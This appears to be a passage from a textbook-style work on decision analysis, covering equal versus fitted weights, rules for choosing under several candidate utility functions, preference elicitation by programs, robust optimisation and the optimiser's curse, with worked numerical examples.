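Analysts often build a utility function by scoring options on several attributes, multiplying each score by a weight and adding the results. The weights are usually the hardest part to estimate. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes collected evidence that equal weights often work well. One example used application data to predict how teachers at the University of Oregon would later rate their graduate students. Predictions that weighted each item in the applications equally had a correlation of 0.48 with the ratings. Statistically fitted weights gave a correlation of only 0.38 when applied to new students, because those weights partly reflected chance patterns in the original group. The admissions committee's own judgements had a correlation of 0.19.

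Equal weights did not always do better than fitted weights. In distinguishing psychotic from neurotic patients by their personality test scores, equal weights reached 0.34 and fitted weights reached 0.46. Equal weights also work only if somebody knows whether more or less of each attribute is better.

The decision analysts Detlof von Winterfeldt and Ward Edwards pointed out a related reason why rough numbers can be good enough. Expected utility often changes very little near the best choice, a pattern they called a flat maximum. Suppose a man divides £100 a week between meals out and concerts. His utility is 0.6 times the logarithm of his spending on meals plus 0.4 times the logarithm of his spending on concerts, so his best plan is to spend £60 on meals and £40 on concerts. If he uses equal weights and spends £50 on each, he loses as much utility as if he had £2 less and divided the rest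 perfectly. If he reverses the weights and spends £40 on meals, the loss is equivalent to about £8. Doubling the error roughly quadruples the loss, so small errors do little harm.

The man can adjust his spending by a pound at a time, but the woman with offers in Leeds and Lyon can't take part of a job. A small change in the weights she gives to her parents and her work can switch her from one city to the other. If the two jobs are nearly tied, the switch makes little difference to how well off she is, but if her weights are very inaccurate, she may choose a much worse job.

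Equal weights also work best when options that are good in one respect tend to be good in others. Suppose two attributes vary equally and their true weights are 0.8 and 0.2. If the correlation between the attributes is 0.5, equally weighted scores have a correlation of 0.94 with the true scores. If it is −0.9, that figure falls to 0.36. Serious choices are often closer to the second case, because once a person has discarded every option that is worse than another on both attributes, choosing more of one attribute means accepting less of the other.

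### Four rules and three treatments

Suppose a doctor has to choose a treatment for Victor, who is unconscious. From what Victor has told his family, two utility functions fit him about equally well. One puts more weight on a long life and the other on comfort. For now, assume that both functions use a common scale.

| Treatment | Long-life function | Comfort function | Average | Largest regret |
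|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| Y | 6 | 5 | 5.5 | 4 |
| Z | 1 | 9 | 5 | 9 |

No treatment beats another under both functions. The most permissive rule, maximality, allows any option unless the agent strictly prefers another available option to it. By the standard of the multi-utility theorem, Victor has no preference between any two of these treatments, so maximality allows all three and doesn't help the doctor choose.

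A stricter rule, which the philosopher Isaac Levi called E-admissibility, allows only options that are best under at least one candidate function. X is best under the long-life function and Z under the comfort function. Y is best under neither, and it is not best under any weighted average of them. If the long-life function has weight α and the comfort function 1 − α, the treatments score

X: 4 + 6α, Y: 5 + α, Z: 9 − 8α.

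Y is at least as good as X only if α is at most 0.2, and at least as good as Z only if α is at least 4/9. No value of α satisfies both conditions, so the rule excludes Y.

The test has to include the weighted averages. If Y scored 8 and 7 instead, it still wouldn't be best under either function, but it would come first under their equal average, with 7.5 against 7 for X. Adding averages to a set of utility functions doesn't change the preferences it represents, so a doctor who tested only the two original functions would reject Y because of how she had written the set down, even though nothing in Victor's preferences justified it.

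One argument for excluding the original Y is that a lottery between X and Z can beat it. A 0.7 chance of X and a 0.3 chance of Z scores 7.3 under the long-life function and 5.5 under the comfort function, while Y scores 6 and 5. If the doctor may use a lottery, even maximality excludes Y. If the hospital forbids lotteries, Victor's known preferences give her no reason to rule Y out.

Minimax regret chooses Y. An option's regret under a utility function is how far it falls short of the best option under that function, and the rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. X's largest regret is 5, if comfort is what matters to Victor, and Z's is 9, if long life is. Y's regret is 4 in either case. A lottery would again do better, since a 9/14 chance of X and a 5/14 chance of Z reduces the largest regret to about 3.2.

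Awkwardly, the rule's choice between X and Y can depend on whether Z is available. Suppose the hospital runs out of treatment Z. X's largest regret falls to 1, because only Y now beats it under the comfort function, while Y's stays at 4. Under the rule, the doctor should then switch from Y to X, although she was not going to use Z. A utility function can't produce this switch, since its ranking of X and Y doesn't depend on what else is available.

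X comes first if the two functions are weighted equally. The doctor doesn't need exact weights, since this holds whenever the long-life function has a weight above 5/14, or about 0.36. If Victor has one of the two functions and she doesn't know which, the weights can be her probabilities, and she can look for evidence of which one he has. If Victor is himself torn between long life and comfort, there is no fact about which function is his, so by picking weights she makes a tradeoff that he hasn't made.

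Averaging also has the scale problem that Aneri faced with her present and later selves. Halving the long-life numbers gives Z a higher average than X, 4.75 against 4.5. Minimax regret has the same problem, since multiplying the long-life numbers by 0.4 makes Z the option with the smallest maximum regret. Maximality and E-admissibility avoid the problem because they never require comparing amounts under different functions, which is also why they so often permit several options.

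### Averaging over possible functions

*A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) models a program that chooses on behalf of a user whose utility function is unknown. The program averages expected utility over a probability distribution of the functions the user might have, as Cyert and DeGroot's agent did for its own tastes. Because expected utility is itself an average, the program gets the same answer by first averaging each outcome's utility over those functions. If the mountains are equally likely to have any utility from 0.3 to 0.6, the program can treat their utility as 0.45.

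Chajewska and Koller (2000), in *Utilities as Random Variables*, estimated a distribution over a person's possible utility functions from a database of other people's partly elicited ones. This resembles Pettigrew's proposal that a prospective parent start from how other parents value parenthood. Both require deciding which other people are similar enough to the person in question.

Boutilier (2003) returned to the average, which he called expected expected utility, and noted that the resulting decisions depend on exactly how one represents each function. His earlier model uses the zero-one rule, which Pettigrew rejected for a person's successive selves. In that paper, Boutilier acknowledged that the average makes sense only if the functions are calibrated against one another, and suggested that readers worried about this think of utility as expected money.

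### Which question to ask next

A program that can question the user doesn't need to learn the whole function. It needs only the parts that could change its choice, and each question costs the user time and effort. Suppose a booking program can offer a client one of two things:

- a voucher that gives the coast with probability 0.75 and home otherwise
- a mystery trip that goes to a lake or a city with equal chances.

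On the client's scale, the coast is worth 1 and home 0. The lake and the city could each be worth anything from 0 to 1. The program can ask standard-gamble questions, such as whether the client prefers the lake to a lottery that gives the coast with probability l and home otherwise.

In *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, Wang and Boutilier compared three ways to choose a question when the program has limits on the utilities but no probabilities for them. The voucher is worth 0.75. If the client loves both the lake and the city, the trip is worth 1, so the voucher's largest regret is 0.25. The trip's largest regret is 0.75, because the client might value both places at 0. The program would therefore choose the voucher if it had to stop now.

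One method is to ask the question whose less helpful answer reduces regret the most. Here, every question has an answer that doesn't reduce regret. If the client says yes to any question about the lake, she might still love both places, so the voucher's regret stays at 0.25. The same is true if she says yes to any question about the city.

Another method averages the regret left by the two answers. If the client says no when l is 0.5, the lake is worth at most 0.5, so the trip is worth at most 0.75 and the voucher is at least as good as the trip. Regret is then 0 after a no and 0.25 after a yes, an average of 0.125. But the average is the same for every l from 0 to 0.5, so a program using this method might ask whether the client prefers the lake to a zero chance of the coast. The lake is already known to be worth at least as much as home, so the answer would add no information, and the program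 could ask the same question forever.

The remaining method weights each answer by how likely it is. If the program treats every value of the lake as equally likely, the probability of a no is zero at l = 0 and one half at l = 0.5. The best question is then the one at l = 0.5, which cuts expected regret from 0.25 to 0.125. Wang and Boutilier found that this method did considerably better than the other two in their tests, and proved that it does not get stuck in these ways.

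All three methods look only one question ahead, which can be a mistake. Suppose the program instead maximises average utility and treats every value of the lake and the city as equally likely. The trip is worth 0.5 on average, so it prefers the voucher. Even if it learned that the lake was worth almost 1, the trip would be worth just under 0.75. No single answer can change the program's choice, so if it values questions one at a time, it won't ask any.

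Two answers can change the decision. If the client says yes to the lake and then to the city at l = 2/3, each is worth 5/6 on average, and the trip beats the voucher by about 0.083. She says yes to both one time in nine, so the option to ask both questions is worth about 0.009. The program only needs to ask about the city if she says yes to the lake, so asking is worthwhile if each question lowers her utility by less than about 0.007.

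In a 2002 paper, Boutilier valued such sequences using a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model for acting step by step when part of the situation is hidden. Here the hidden part is the user's utility function. Each question carries a penalty and gives some information about the function, and making the decision ends the process. The model allows for mistakes by assuming that users answer each type of question wrongly at known rates. But it assumes that a user's utility function never changes. If a user's tastes shifted between questions, the program would treat the new answers as mistakes. The model also doesn't allow for questions that influence the answers, as the arbitrary prices did in Ariely and colleagues' experiments.

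### Offering a choice as a question

Suppose Victor wakes up, and the doctor can show him two of the three treatments and let him choose. She thinks the long-life and comfort functions are equally likely. If she shows him X and Y, which have the two highest averages, he will pick X if he wants a long life, for a score of 10, and Y if he wants comfort, for a score of 5, so the average is 7.5. Showing him X and Z gives an average of 9.5, although Z has the lowest average of the three on its own.

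She could also ask Victor to choose between X and Y only to learn what he wants. If he picks Y, she learns that he wants comfort and can give him Z, which he would like even more, so the question is worth 9.5. But she can get the same 9.5 directly by replacing Y with Z, which she would recommend after he picks Y, and offering him X and Z.

*Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2011) proved that if each option in any set used as a question is replaced with the best recommendation after the user picks it, the new set is at least as good to choose from as the old one was to learn from. It follows that the best set of a given size to recommend is also the best single question of that size, if people pick their favourite without error. The result holds both for a program that averages over possible utility functions and for one that minimises regret.

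If people choose with the random error that the logit model describes, the best set to recommend is still a nearly optimal question. The result also greatly reduces computing time. In one problem with 506 options, finding the best question by exact calculation took two weeks, while repeatedly applying the replacement step took 0.05 seconds. This faster method can produce a set that is not quite the best, but in most simulations it led to the best product after a few questions.

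### Planning for the worst function

Victor has only two candidate functions. In an ordinary interview, each answer rules some functions out, but infinitely many remain. Nau notes that if we know finitely many of a person's preferences, the functions that fit them form a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners. The difference in expected utility between two options is always largest at a corner, so a computer can find the largest difference without checking every function. Wang and Boutilier did this with linear programming. Braziunas and Boutilier (2012) developed similar methods for products with many attributes, where there can be too many possible combinations to compare one by one.

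Armbruster and Delage (2015), in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty When Preference Information Is Incomplete*, considered every utility function consistent with what is known about a person, such as some of her choices between lotteries and her aversion to risk. They showed how to use robust optimisation to find the decision whose lowest expected utility across all these functions is as high as possible.

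Suppose an investor's utility is 0 for nothing and 1 for £100, and she prefers a sure £40 to an even chance of £100 or nothing. The utility of £40 is then at least 0.5. If we know only that she prefers more money to less, the utility of £60 might be barely above 0.5. If we also know that she avoids risk, her utility graph never falls below a straight line joining two of its points. The line from 0.5 at £40 to 1 at £100 passes through 0.67 at £60, so the utility of £60 is at least 0.67. The robust rule would therefore give her a sure £60 rather than a 0.6 chance of £100, because every utility function that fits what we know about her ranks the £60 higher.

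If the chance of £100 were 0.7, the rule would choose the lottery, because 0.7 is above the lowest possible value of £60. But £60 could be worth 0.9 to her, and the rule doesn't take into account how much she might gain by taking the sure sum. In Victor's case, it chooses Y, whose lower score is 5. It would still choose Y if X scored 100 under the long-life function instead of 10, although the doctor would then be giving up a possible gain of 94 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Minimax regret would switch to X.

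The worst-case rule's choice also depends on where each function has its zero. Adding 5 to all of Victor's comfort scores doesn't change the preferences they represent, but it raises X's lower score to 9 and Y's only to 6, so the rule switches to X. Armbruster and Delage also studied a version of the rule that compares certainty equivalents. An even chance of £100 or nothing was worth £25 to Omar under one of his functions and £50 under the other, so this version values it at £25, the lower amount. Rescaling either function doesn't change these amounts, because they are in pounds.

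### The optimiser's curse

An analyst whose estimates are right on average should still expect the option that looks best to turn out worse than estimated. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. Suppose three options are all worth 0, and the analyst's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The analyst picks the option with the highest estimate, which is on average about 0.85 too high.

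The inflation grows with the number of options, but more and more slowly. According to Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022), in *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?*, it is 0.56 with two options, 1.54 with ten and 1.74 with fifteen. With thirty, it is around 2. If every error were at most e, the chosen option could be at most e worse than it looked, however many options there were, but normally distributed errors have no such limit. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) considers options that an analyst compares by adding up results, such as treatments assessed on the same series of patients, and proves that the total inflation is exactly the sum of a contribution from each patient.

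The curse is weaker when the options' true values differ, because the best option then tends to be chosen on merit. Smith and Winkler (2007), correcting figures in their earlier paper, gave these results for three options with evenly spaced true values. Gaps and disappointment are in units of the errors' standard deviation.

| Gap between true values | Expected disappointment | Chance of picking the best |
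|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The original paper reported a disappointment of only 0.22 at a gap of 1, so the curse fades more slowly than it first appeared to.

If the three options are equally good, it does not matter which one the analyst picks. The inflation matters when the analyst compares the winner with something whose value is better known. An option certain to be worth 0.5 would look worse than the apparent best of the three, whose estimate averages 0.85 although its true value is 0. A reader of *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* gave a similar example with boxes of gold coins. One box has an accurate label of 50 coins, and nine have unreliable labels, the highest of which is 60. The reader generated those nine labels by adding random errors to 45, so the box marked 60 was a worse choice than the one marked 50.

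Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence and combine it with what the analyst knew beforehand. Suppose the true values of options of this kind are normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation τ, and the estimate v has an error with standard deviation σ. The best guess at the true value is then

m + (v − m) × τ²/(τ² + σ²).

This moves less reliable estimates further towards the mean. If m is 0.5 and τ is 0.2, an option estimated at 0.6 with an error of 0.1 becomes 0.58. One estimated at 0.8 with an error of 0.4 becomes 0.56, so the order reverses. If every estimate is equally reliable, the order stays the same and the analyst only lowers her expectations. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that its author had published a similar method a year after Smith and Winkler's original paper.

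Commenters on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that it is often unclear what to assume beforehand. This is a serious objection because the assumption can determine the choice. If m were 0.7 in the example above, the adjusted values would be 0.62 and 0.72, and the less reliable estimate would still be higher. An analyst with records of similar past decisions can estimate m and τ from them, but somebody facing a new kind of choice has to guess.

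Vilkkumaa and Liesiö measured the curse in 5,610 decisions about transport projects between 2000 and 2014, each with up to 33 alternatives. Together, the chosen projects cost $2.77 billion more than estimated. Only about 24% of this overrun came from estimates that were too low across the board, although observers usually blame overruns on optimism or on contractors who deliberately bid too low. The rest came from picking the alternatives that looked cheapest. The researchers inferred this split with a statistical model, since nobody knows what the rejected alternatives would have cost. If they are right, correcting the forecasters' general optimism would remove only a small part of the overrun.

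An error in a utility function can affect many options at once, unlike an error about a single project, because the same function rates every option. If a doctor's interviews overstate the utility of living with pain by 0.1, every treatment that leaves patients in the same pain is overrated by the same amount. Comparing more of these treatments doesn't increase that error. But they all look better than they should compared with a treatment that cures the pain, and adjusting the estimates for random error won't correct this.
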